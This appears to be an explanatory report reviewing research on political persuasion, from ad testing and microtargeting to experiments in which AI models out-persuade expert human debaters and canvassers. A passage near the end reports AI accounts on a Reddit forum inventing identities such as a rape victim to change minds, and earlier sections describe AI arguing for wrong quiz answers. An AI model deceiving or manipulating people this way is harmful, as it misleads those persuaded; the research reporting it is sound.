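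The professionals and the public both did barely better than chance. Members of the public overestimated the messages' effects, but once the researchers allowed for that, the professionals' predictions were not meaningfully better. Neither experience nor expertise in the issue helped. Of the professionals, 91% said they were directly involved in developing messages, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, relates from an interview with Broockman that the experts' predictions weren't even consistent with each other, so they did not share a mistaken conventional wisdom.

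The test was somewhat harsh because even a perfect forecaster would have appeared to make mistakes. The researchers collected fewer than 400 responses per message on average, so the measured effects contained a lot of chance error. But they scored both groups against the same measurements, so this error doesn't explain why the professionals had no clear advantage.

Experts did better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, where academics and practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about face masks more accurately than laypeople did. Every group still overestimated the effects.

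### Do general rules help?

Persuaders could manage without good instincts if research gave them reliable rules, such as "tell a story" or "answer the other side's arguments". In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices like these, with 280,591 participants. The typical choice had a correlation of only about 0.10 with persuasion.

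That is small for psychology but not for election campaigns. If about half the audience ends up agreeing, a correlation of 0.10 means a gap of about ten percentage points between the two versions. Real gaps are probably smaller, because studies with weak results may be missing from the literature, as O'Keefe and Hoeken warn. Many of the studies also covered subjects such as health or charity, where people may have weaker loyalties than in elections.

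The greater problem is that the better choice in one study is often the worse choice in the next. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated a prediction interval for each choice, the range in which the result of another similar study would probably fall. For 28 of the 30 choices, the range included both positive and negative values. Stories, for example, had a small average advantage of 0.07 over other formats, but the next study's result could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.11 to 0.24. Rules for particular combinations of audience and message were no more reliable, since 99% of their ranges also included both positive and negative values.

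One exception was giving more evidence, which had an average correlation of 0.23, ranging from 0.04 to 0.40. This fits the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that AI models persuade best when told to use facts. The other exception was a sales trick in which the persuader briefly confuses people with an odd phrase and then restates the offer attractively. It did well consistently, but the evidence comes from only 14 studies with 1,106 participants.

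### An archive of campaign experiments

Many campaigns now test their own advertisements. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses 146 experiments that 51 Democratic and left-leaning campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020. The campaigns tested 617 video advertisements on about 500,000 people through Swayable, a commercial testing service. Some of Swayable's staff co-authored the study. The dataset includes every eligible experiment regardless of result, so it avoids the publication bias that affects most reviews.

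Respondents watched either an advertisement or a public service announcement on a subject such as texting while driving. They rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to vote for a candidate. Hewitt and colleagues rescaled the answers to 0 to 100, so the effects are in points on that scale. Converting the answers into votes gave similar results. The researchers also removed the variation that chance would produce to estimate how much the true effects varied.

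| Elections | Average effect | Standard deviation of true effects | 95% interval for the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below president | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.90 to 1.99 |
| 2020, below president | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.00 to 0.85 |
| 2020, president | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.14 to 0.50 |

Across the three sets of elections, the standard deviation of advertisements' effects was about half the average effect, so advertisements were commonly 50% more or less persuasive than average. This large relative difference is tiny in absolute terms, since in the presidential race an advertisement one standard deviation above average would move voters by about 1.2 points instead of 0.85.

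To find out what the more effective advertisements had in common, research assistants rated features such as tone, emotion, use of facts, production quality and the kind of person speaking. Features that were associated with larger effects in one set of elections usually were not in the others. The only consistent result in 39 comparisons was that "pushier" advertisements raised candidates' favourability more in both sets of 2020 races. Their effects on voting intentions were not consistently larger, and the raters often disagreed about which advertisements were pushy.

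Hewitt and colleagues think lessons fail to carry over because voters' concerns change and because people interpret each advertisement in light of what else they have heard. An advertisement about a candidate's experience as a prosecutor might do little until an opponent attacks that record. Some of the lessons may also have been false from the start, since anyone who checks dozens of features will by chance find a few that seem to work.

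These two explanations are hard to separate. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a message appealing to reciprocity appeared to make people more willing to follow public health guidelines early in the COVID-19 pandemic. When the researchers tested it again about two weeks later, under nearly identical conditions, they found no significant effect. They couldn't tell whether the first result was a fluke or people's views of the pandemic had hardened since.

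### What testing is worth

A campaign can gain from testing even if it never learns why one advertisement beats another. Suppose it makes several, tests them all and runs the one with the best result. If the true effects follow a bell curve, then:

expected gain = m × τ²/√(τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects, and s is the standard error of each advertisement's test result. The multiplier m is how far the highest of several random draws typically lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five advertisements and 1.54 for ten.

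In the presidential race, a perfect test of ten advertisements would add about 0.52 points to the average effect of 0.85. A realistic test, with 2,500 people per advertisement and no information about their earlier views, would have a standard error of one point, which reduces the expected gain to 0.17 points.

Hewitt and colleagues simulated how much a typical Senate campaign would gain from testing its advertisements. They assumed that the campaign pays $15,000 to make each advertisement and $2.50 for each survey respondent. They also assumed that without testing it gains one vote per $200 of spending, a figure from Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw. The best strategy was to spend 10% to 13% of the media budget on making and testing alternatives. With a budget of $1 million, testing would raise the votes gained from 5,000 to about 6,600. With $5 million, it would raise them from 25,000 to about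 40,200, cutting the cost per vote to $124.

Testing helps rich campaigns most, because they can afford more of it and then show the winning advertisement to more people. Producing six advertisements at $15,000 each would use up most of the testing budget of a $1 million campaign, so cheaper production with AI could narrow this gap.

The simulation assumes that differences between advertisements in a survey shrink in proportion when the advertisements run on television. Hewitt and colleagues know of no test of this assumption. Some advertisements might do well in a survey but be forgotten sooner. But there is some evidence that test results last. When researchers retested a set of policy advertisements after six months, those that had done better the first time tended to do better again. In *What's at stake in political messaging?*, Hewitt (2022) also found that online experiments measure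 lasting changes in attitude as well as immediate reactions.

### What machines add

A chatbot can run many more trials than a canvasser. Detecting a one-point difference between two messages would take 78,400 conversations. Chen and colleagues calculated a cost of $2.39 per conversation with paid participants, which would bring the total to about $187,000. A company whose chatbot had 100 million daily users could get that many conversations in a day from fewer than one in a thousand of them. But it would still need to measure users' opinions, since people who chat for longer or respond warmly haven't necessarily changed their minds.

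Developers also don't have to test every message separately. If they train a model on many conversations in which people rated their opinions before and after, it can learn patterns that apply to several subjects, so a conversation about pensions may improve a later one about housing. Hackenburg and colleagues found that training models further for persuasion made them up to 51% more persuasive. These patterns could still go out of date, as many of the apparent lessons of the 2018 advertisements did.

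The cheapest option would be to have a model predict an experiment's result instead of running it. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the actual effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. But the experiments covered many subjects and treatments, and predicting that a strong treatment will beat a weak one is easier than choosing the better of two similar advertisements.

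Newer models predict results more accurately, but their errors are still large compared with the differences between advertisements. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economics studies and checked their forecasts against results released after the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average result of the other studies.

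For a yes/no question on which opinion is evenly split, 0.053 standard deviations is about 2.7 percentage points. That is roughly eight times the standard deviation of true effects among the presidential advertisements. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because some of the measured error comes from noise in the studies. A model might also overestimate every advertisement's effect by the same amount and still rank the advertisements correctly. But Vivalt's studies were not about persuasive messages, so they don't show how well a model would rank advertisements.

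Website tests come closer to the choice a campaign faces, because they compare two versions of the same page. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, a paper from the company Squoosh, Dooskin (2026) had AI models guess from screenshots which version had won. The models' guesses agreed with the real outcomes at only about 0.2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Fifteen human experts scored about zero. Some of the models' guesses that were counted as wrong may have been right, since 44% of the recorded winners in the main collection came from tests without a statistically significant result.

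Asking more models didn't help much, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Agreement between models ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, so 16 votes were worth only about two independent ones.

Predictions work better when combined with some human data. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, estimated how often people would click on headlines from the website Upworthy. Phrasing headlines as questions had reduced the actual click rate by 0.12 percentage points. The model's raw predictions showed 39% of that effect, and adjusting them using real results raised the figure to 68%. A campaign could similarly use a model to discard weak advertisements, then test the rest on people.

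Models may have more trouble predicting the effects of changing circumstances. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments, but only 47% of the interactions, which are effects that depend on some other condition. A campaign needs to predict interactions to know whether a message will still work after a scandal or an opponent's attack. Newer models may do better, but none can take account of an attack that hasn't happened yet.

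Messages differ little in their effects, so even perfect prediction would bring only a small gain. Suppose a campaign used AI to make a thousand presidential advertisements instead of ten, and their effects varied as much as those in the archive. If the campaign could identify the best one with certainty, its gain over an average advertisement would be about 1.1 points, up from 0.52 with ten. If it had to test each one on 2,500 people, the gain would be only about 0.35 points, and the respondents alone would cost $6.25 million.

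## Does fitting the message to the person make it more persuasive?

A message with little effect on average may persuade some people and put others off. A campaign that could tell these people apart could choose whom to contact (targeting) or change the message to suit each person (tailoring). Writing a separate message for every voter used to be far too expensive, but AI models can now do it for almost nothing. However, most experiments find little or no gain from tailoring, largely because a good message tends to work about equally well on different kinds of people.

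### When it pays to treat people differently

Suppose a campaign for a bus lane has one message about journey times and another about safety. Half the voters are commuters and half are parents of young children. The table gives invented effects in percentage points.

| Voters | Journey times | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Commuters | 4 | 2 |
| Parents | 1 | 3 |
| Everyone | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Either message, sent to everyone, persuades 2.5 people in 100. Sending each group its better message persuades 3.5, a gain of 40%. In general:

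gain from tailoring = average of each group's best effect − average effect of the best single message

Tailoring helps only if different groups respond best to different messages. If the message about journey times moved parents by three points and the other message moved them by one, parents would still respond less than commuters, but journey times would be the better message for both groups and tailoring would add nothing. Targeting could still help a campaign that could afford to contact only half the voters, because the journey-times message would move commuters by four points and parents by three.

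The campaign also has to predict who belongs to which group. In the original example, if it guesses correctly with probability q, the average effect is 1.5 + 2q points. Guessing correctly 60% of the time gives 2.7 points, barely more than a single message achieves, and guessing wrong more often than right does worse than a single message. In the experiments on donation appeals in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones.

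Some studies exaggerate the benefit of tailoring by comparing matched messages with mismatched ones. In the example, that comparison gives a difference of two points (3.5 against 1.5). But a campaign without personal data would send everyone the best single message, so the real gain from tailoring is one point.

### How much do responses vary?

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested whether small average effects hide large ones that cancel out. During the 2016 presidential campaign, they ran 59 experiments with 34,000 Americans and 49 advertisements. Respondents watched either campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement, then answered a short survey. They kept the design almost the same from March to November, so differences in method were unlikely to explain differences in the results.

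On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intention by 0.7 percentage points. Effects were similar for attack and positive advertisements, and for advertisements from candidates and from outside groups. They were also similar among Democrats, Republicans and independents, and in competitive and safe states.

Effects on voting intention had an estimated standard deviation of two percentage points across experiments, which is small in absolute terms but nearly three times the average effect. However, the estimate is imprecise, and the results were statistically consistent with no real variation. If some advertisements do work better than others, that could also be a reason to test them and show everyone the best one. Tailoring improves on that approach only if different advertisements work best for different people.

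Coppock and colleagues found one sign that fitting the message to the person helps. Democrats responded to pro-Democratic advertisements but not to pro-Republican ones, although Republicans showed no equivalent preference. This is little help to a campaign that wants to win over its opponents' supporters.

Their results also suggest why so many theories hold that persuasion depends on the right match. Only four of the 59 effects on opinions of candidates were individually large enough to stand out, and three of those were in the wrong direction. If journals had published only those four, researchers might have looked for reasons why advertisements backfired in May and October. But the surveys did not measure personality, moral values or interest in politics, and the campaigns made most of the advertisements for a mass audience, so messages designed for particular people might produce larger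 differences.

### Choosing the right advertisement for each person

MIT News' *Study* describes a test of tailoring by Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues (2023). They showed over 23,000 people video advertisements about an immigration bill or a universal basic income and measured how different kinds of people responded. They then used a statistical model to choose an advertisement for each person in a new group, based on one to four personal characteristics. Other participants saw the advertisement that had done best overall, or one chosen at random.

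Choosing which advertisement to show each person by a single characteristic, such as political party, was about 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best advertisement. Using more characteristics added no further benefit. This weakens the case for microtargeting, which relies on combining many pieces of personal data.

A shortage of data may be part of the reason. Four yes/no characteristics divide people into 16 groups. If the researchers had tested ten advertisements for each policy, they would have had only about 72 people per advertisement in each group. Statistical models can share information between groups, but small differences would still be hard to find.

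The benefit also varied substantially between the two policies, and it disappeared in a second experiment, where the model chose which issue to raise with each person. The researchers, quoted in a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, concluded that choosing the issue this way was no better than showing everyone one well-tested advertisement. It did beat showing people untested advertisements, so that advantage came from testing the advertisements rather than matching them to each person.

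Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, asked British adults to choose between climate messages built from different promises and arguments. They used the answers to build one broadly popular message and to predict which promises and arguments would appeal to each person in a new sample. The broad message raised support for net-zero policies from 42% to 52%. Messages assembled for each person from those predictions beat it only among people who already supported climate action.

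Messages built from pieces that a person would probably dislike reduced their support by more than well-matched messages increased it. A campaign against a policy might therefore gain more from personal data than a campaign for it.

### Matching personality

The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from commercial advertising. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), the psychologist Sandra Matz and colleagues ran three field experiments that reached over 3.5 million people. They inferred people's personalities from their online behaviour and showed them advertisements written for, say, extraverts or introverts. Advertisements that matched the person's personality brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones.

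These experiments measured real purchases, which most research on tailoring does not. But the advertising platform chose which people within each audience saw each advertisement, instead of assigning them at random. Platforms try to show advertisements to users who are likely to respond, so the matched advertisements may have sold more partly because they reached people who were already more likely to buy. A large percentage increase can also mean few extra sales. If one viewer in 10,000 would buy after seeing an ordinary advertisement, a 50% increase means one extra sale for every 20,000 viewers.

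AI can write such messages automatically. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), ChatGPT wrote messages to suit people's personalities, moral values or motives, such as whether they cared more about gains or avoiding losses. The matched messages influenced attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health.

The benefit in politics looks smaller. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Almog Simchon and colleagues calculated that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade about 2,490 more people in every 100,000. Replacing the worst match with the best would persuade 11,405 more, so the estimate depends heavily on the comparison. Even the lower figure is probably too high, because the researchers counted people as persuaded if they rated an advertisement as persuasive, and people can do that without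 changing their minds.

Tailoring to moral values seems particularly unreliable. Hewitt tested whether a message works better when its language appeals to a particular group's values, and found mixed results across issues.

### Messages that AI writes for one person

An AI model could in theory find an argument that suits only one person, because it doesn't have to choose from a fixed set of advertisements. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, appeared to show that such tailoring works. They had 900 people debate social and political questions for about ten minutes with another person or with OpenAI's GPT-4. In half the debates, they told the opponent the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

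GPT-4 with this information beat human opponents 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. GPT-4 without this information did not do significantly better than humans, and humans did not benefit from having it. The original article concluded that personalisation gave GPT-4 a significant advantage.

That conclusion rested on a calculation error. Salvi and colleagues published an *Author Correction* in September 2026, and the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal information is no longer statistically significant. Personalisation raised the odds of greater agreement with the AI by 49%, but the 95% interval runs from a 3% fall to a 128% rise. Each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates, so a large benefit remains possible. But personalisation made little difference to GPT-4's writing style, and the experiment can't establish that it made the arguments more persuasive.

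Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran larger tests in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. Their two experiments, on immigration and on politics in schools, had 3,681 participants in total. GPT-4 argued against each person's view in one of four ways:

- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the person's background, including religion, income, occupation, party and ideology
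- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly
- a six-turn conversation in which it helped people to find their own reasons to change their minds

Opinions generally moved by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the generic message, and helping people find their own reasons often did worst. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points. If the generic message moved people by three points, the experiments would probably have detected a 70% gain from tailoring but could have missed a 30% gain.

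Other tests with large samples had similar results. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) compared GPT-4's tailored messages with its best generic one in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 points and the generic one by 6.20, a difference that could be due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues found only a small benefit from personalising AI conversations in their British experiments.

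One possible reason is that a model asked for its most persuasive message already picks arguments with wide appeal. Knowing that a woman is 45, Catholic and a nurse may not help it find a better argument for her. Argyle and colleagues suggest that information that is harder to get might matter more, or that personal knowledge might help mainly by creating a bond between two people.

### Richer data and longer memories

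Chatbots that people use every day can learn much more about them than their age and party. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether this knowledge makes people more receptive to advice. For five days, 992 participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day talking to a chatbot about their relationships. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long survey about the person's life, habits and psychology, and a third had no information about the person.

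Participants noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot, find it more competent, or become more likely to accept impossible suggestions from it. Participants became more willing to take the chatbot's advice over the five days, whichever version they used.

After the first conversation, participants with either personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice than those with the ordinary one, by about 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may feel intrusive. But the chatbot with a memory had nothing stored in it on the first day. Both personalised versions had the same instructions on how to personalise their answers, and those instructions, rather than the personal data, may have caused the difference.

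In a separate task at the end, participants who had used the chatbot with a memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and could easily be a fluke. Participants had also agreed to seek the chatbot's advice, and it may be harder to use personal knowledge to change a firm political opinion.

Advice may influence people even when it isn't personalised. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment in which 407 people made decisions in a fictional scenario, suggests that people defer to an AI assistant more than to an expert even when the assistant knows nothing about them.

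### Finding persuadable voters

Targeting can help even when one message is best for everyone. Kalla and Broockman, in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, describe how the canvassing organisation Working America ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to find groups of voters who responded well, then concentrated on those groups. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing voters by polling, experience and intuition. Follow-up experiments suggested that these groups remained persuadable until election day.

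If the extra votes were real, they were cheap, at $24 to $143 each based on the earlier estimates of $1.33 to $8 per conversation, not counting the cost of the experiments. But the group that does best in an experiment usually owes part of its result to chance, and the pooled effect of the late, retargeted canvassing was only about one point. Targeting by experiment is promising, but this case doesn't show that a campaign can expect 5.6 extra votes per 100 conversations.

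*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) argues that researchers focus too much on average effects and neglect the groups that campaigns target. Averages can hide opposite effects on different groups, as they did in Aggarwal and colleagues' online advertising experiment, but each of those effects was under half a percentage point.

Better targeting also doesn't necessarily win more votes. Suppose a canvasser's visit would move one voter in ten by six points and the rest not at all. The average effect would be 0.6 points, almost the same as Kalla and Broockman's estimate of 0.58 for late personal contact. A campaign that visited only the persuadable tenth would gain six votes per 100 conversations instead of 0.6, but its total would be the same as if it had visited everyone. Targeting would win more votes only if the campaign couldn't otherwise make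 enough visits, or if its visits had been driving some voters away.

Tailoring could increase the total, but probably not by much. If it raised the 0.58-point effect by 70%, the largest gain over a well-tested message in these political experiments, the effect would be about one point, still far below the 11-point effect in the Philadelphia primary.

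## What happened when expert persuaders were tested against AI?

Selection, preparation and feedback each seem to make human persuaders somewhat better, so a person who had all three might match a machine. Most earlier comparisons couldn't settle this, because they used ordinary people or written messages. In *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, Huang and Wang pooled 121 experiments and found AI communicators about as persuasive as people overall. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) did the same for the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on an evenly split question, which could easily be chance. But only about 1,300 of the 17,422 participants were in experiments with live human persuaders. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad,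 Maier and colleagues (2026) had AI agents repeat the analysis and found a small advantage for AI of 0.14 standard deviations. However, one of their eight studies measured which messages people preferred rather than which persuaded them.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid human persuaders for results. People taking a quiz chatted with a persuader who argued for either the right or the wrong answer to each question. They chose the answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude's lead was about 13 percentage points on the first question but shrank by about a point with each later question, apparently because quiz takers noticed that it sometimes misled them. The human persuaders' success rate stayed level. But the human persuaders were ordinary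 survey participants who wrote an average of 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70, so they may have been weak opponents.

### Recruiting better persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against stronger human persuaders in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on one of ten British policy issues, using three questions with scales from 0 to 100. A website then randomly assigned each participant to an AI model or a human persuader who was online at the same time. The two took turns writing for a median of 14 minutes, and then the participant rated the position again. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human.

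Some participants instead chatted with OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o about a subject unrelated to politics. They served as a control group, because people's answers can change when they face the same questions twice, even if nobody tries to persuade them. The effects below are differences from this group, adjusted for the issue and the participant's earlier opinion. They are given in scale points, which the researchers call percentage points.

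The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They were instructed to rely on facts, the approach that had worked best in the earlier British experiments on AI conversations.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect, scale points | AI's lead, scale points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
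| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The random laypeople had little reason to try hard, since the only prize was £10 for the top tenth. The tournament winners were among the best of 1,154 people who had competed over four rounds, and they had much more to gain. They earned £15 per conversation multiplied by their effect relative to AI's, so someone half as persuasive as AI would get £7.50. The top four in the main experiment also won between £250 and £1,000.

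The debaters competed for the same rewards and also had training and preparation. All had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which ten issues to argue, and the other groups had to use the same ones. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm, and the typical canvasser had already held about 10,000 conversations.

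Selection, motivation, training and preparation together raised the human effect from 4.7 points to 8.3, which closed slightly less than half the gap with AI. The groups differed in too many ways to show how much each advantage contributed. Experience doesn't seem to have added much, since the canvassers did no better than the tournament winners. The canvassers may be better at talking than typing, or they may have learned little from their 10,000 conversations because they got little feedback.

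AI's effect was nearly twice that of the canvassers. If the same ratio applied to late contact in a general election, it would raise Kalla and Broockman's estimate from 0.58 percentage points to about 1.1. But the canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 scale points when they argued about policy with people who had agreed to talk, so a lack of skill is probably not the main reason canvassing does so little in general elections.

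### Differences between persuaders

The experiments also give a rare estimate of how much persuaders differ in skill. After allowing for luck, the standard deviation of persuaders' true effects within a group averaged about 0.7 scale points. At that spread, moving from average to the top 2% would add only about 1.4 points to a persuader's effect.

Persuaders varied more in some groups. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a 0.09% chance that a new tournament winner would beat AI, which implies a standard deviation of roughly two points among winners. A winner who just made the top 2% of that group would be about four points above its average, still less than AI's 5.6-point lead.

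None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded AI's average effect. The highest was 9.9 points, about four points below AI. But persuaders averaged only 8 to 25 conversations each, depending on their group, so the statistical model pulled each estimate strongly towards the group's average. The results are good evidence that people who can beat AI in this setting are rare, but the researchers could easily have failed to recognise one among the 318.

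Persuaders did not get worse as they went on, although many held several conversations back to back. This is more direct evidence on fatigue than the debt-collection study, but the persuaders were typing in sessions of up to four hours, which is much less tiring than a full day of knocking on doors.

### Coaching the debaters

Of the 56 debaters, 43 returned for a second experiment after two four-hour coaching sessions. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations, see how far each had shifted the other person's views, and see what AI would have written at any point.

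After coaching, the debaters wrote more like AI. Their messages grew by about ten words, and they made 54% more checkable claims, which implies a rise from about 3.0 to 4.6 per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 scale point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. It lasted only eight hours, and feedback from single conversations is noisy.

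AI still led the coached debaters by 4.1 points. Before coaching, the debaters had trailed AI by 6.0 points in the same experiment. The table shows a smaller gap of 4.6 points because it averages AI's results over three experiments.

### Slowing the AI down

The second experiment also included a version of AI with reduced throughput, the amount it can say in a given time. Without this limit, AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers therefore delayed this version's replies by an average of 92 seconds and told it to write shorter messages.

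Models often ignore word limits, so the researchers corrected the target every day:

new target = (E − p × M)/(1 − p)

Here E is the length to match, M is the model's average length so far, and p is the share of planned conversations completed. If E is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 words by the halfway point, its target for the rest is (51 − 30)/0.5, or 42 words.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay, seconds | Claims per conversation | Points behind unrestricted AI |
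|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | about 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | about 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | about 12 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | – |

When the AI was slowed to 55 words every minute and a half, it tied with the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). AI's lead over the best human group therefore depended on how much it could write in the time available. It knew far more than the debaters about most subjects, but this gave it no measurable advantage at the slower pace. After about 16 hours of research on ten issues, the debaters knew enough to fill messages of that length.

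Knowledge and skill still mattered, because it took selection, training, research and coaching to bring people up to the slowed AI's level. The slowed AI's effect was about 9.7 points, roughly double that of the random laypeople. Unrestricted AI had an effect of about 13.9 points in these two experiments, some nine points more than the laypeople's. Throughput would account for about four of those nine points, and the advantages that the coached debaters shared with AI for the other five. This split is approximate because it compares groups from different experiments, and because the laypeople may have written less than the debaters, in which case throughput would explain more of the gap.

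The debaters also persuaded more per claim. Tripling AI's claims from 12 to 37 went with a gain of 4.2 points. If every tripling added about the same amount, the slowed AI's 12 claims should have put it about 3.6 points ahead of debaters who made 4.6, but it had no lead. The debaters may have been better at choosing which point to make or at responding to what the other person had said. Alternatively, the models may write badly when they have to be brief.

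### Why would more words persuade people?

Hackenburg and colleagues think throughput helps because it lets AI make more claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effects. Once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, AI had no significant advantage over humans. The number of claims also predicted persuasive effects better than the number of words did.

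Participants' ratings fit this explanation. Slowing the AI down reduced their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only six or seven points.

However, the experiment randomised speed and length together and did not separately randomise the number of claims. Long, fast messages might also persuade people by looking authoritative or by leaving them less time to think of replies. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to vary the number of claims while keeping length and delay the same.

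If claims do matter, each one might add a little, or people might treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. A longer list is also more likely to include a claim that answers the person's real concern. An AI arguing for a bus lane might not need to work out that a shopkeeper is worried about deliveries, because it could cover deliveries along with ten other objections.

Accuracy seems to matter less than the total number of claims. The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation, less than the total number did. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and participants' sense that their partner had lied was only 0.05.

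The data give little support to two other explanations. AI used fewer emphatic words such as "completely" and "totally" than humans did in the later experiments, although Liu and colleagues had linked such words to Claude's advantage in their quiz. The humans also weren't held back by choosing facts over a warmer approach. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, values or open questions than on facts, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

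### Would humans do better elsewhere?

The rules caused some of the humans' low throughput. The website disabled copying and pasting and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. This prevented them from using AI-written text, but it also kept debaters from pasting in a prepared 300-word answer when a common objection came up. Campaign staff who text voters can paste in such answers, so a library of good ones might close part of the gap with AI at little cost.

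AI should lose most of its advantage in throughput on the phone. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, including the time they spent reading and thinking, but people speak at around 150, and an AI cannot talk much faster than that and still be understood. If the tie at equal throughput carried over to speech, the best human persuaders could match AI on the phone, but ordinary ones probably could not. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text, and a voice or a face may also affect persuasion in ways unrelated to speed.

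The persuaders were also strangers to the participants. A friend or a family doctor might do better than a world champion debater because the listener already trusts them. Experienced salespeople and politicians might also do better, but the experiments did not include either as a group.

The participants had chosen to take part in paid research, and people who would never agree to such a conversation might respond differently. Many participants had several conversations, but AI also led in their first session, and in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined. Its lead was larger among people who started out less favourable to the position (8.7 points) than among those who started out more favourable (3.7 points). Part of that difference probably arises because someone who already rates a position at 90 can rise by only ten points.

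Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, doubts that the results carry over to the wider world. Linch places AI's overall persuasive ability between that of a typical person and a typical professional, mainly because its visible effects outside experiments seem modest. This judgement covers a much broader set of skills, including mass persuasion and building relationships, so it can be right even if AI is better than professionals at a 14-minute text conversation. The effects might also be modest because AI persuaders have had few such conversations outside experiments.

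Linch also describes an experiment outside paid research, in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts changed minds more often than about 98% of human users. But the AI invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, so its success may have owed as much to deception as to its arguments. People who ask strangers to change their minds are also an unusually receptive audience.

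### Asking for money

People can agree with a position without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what donations achieve.

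Compared with people in a control chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, and those who talked to AI gave 21.3 pence more. The share of people who gave something was six percentage points higher with AI than with canvassers, but most of AI's advantage came from larger gifts.

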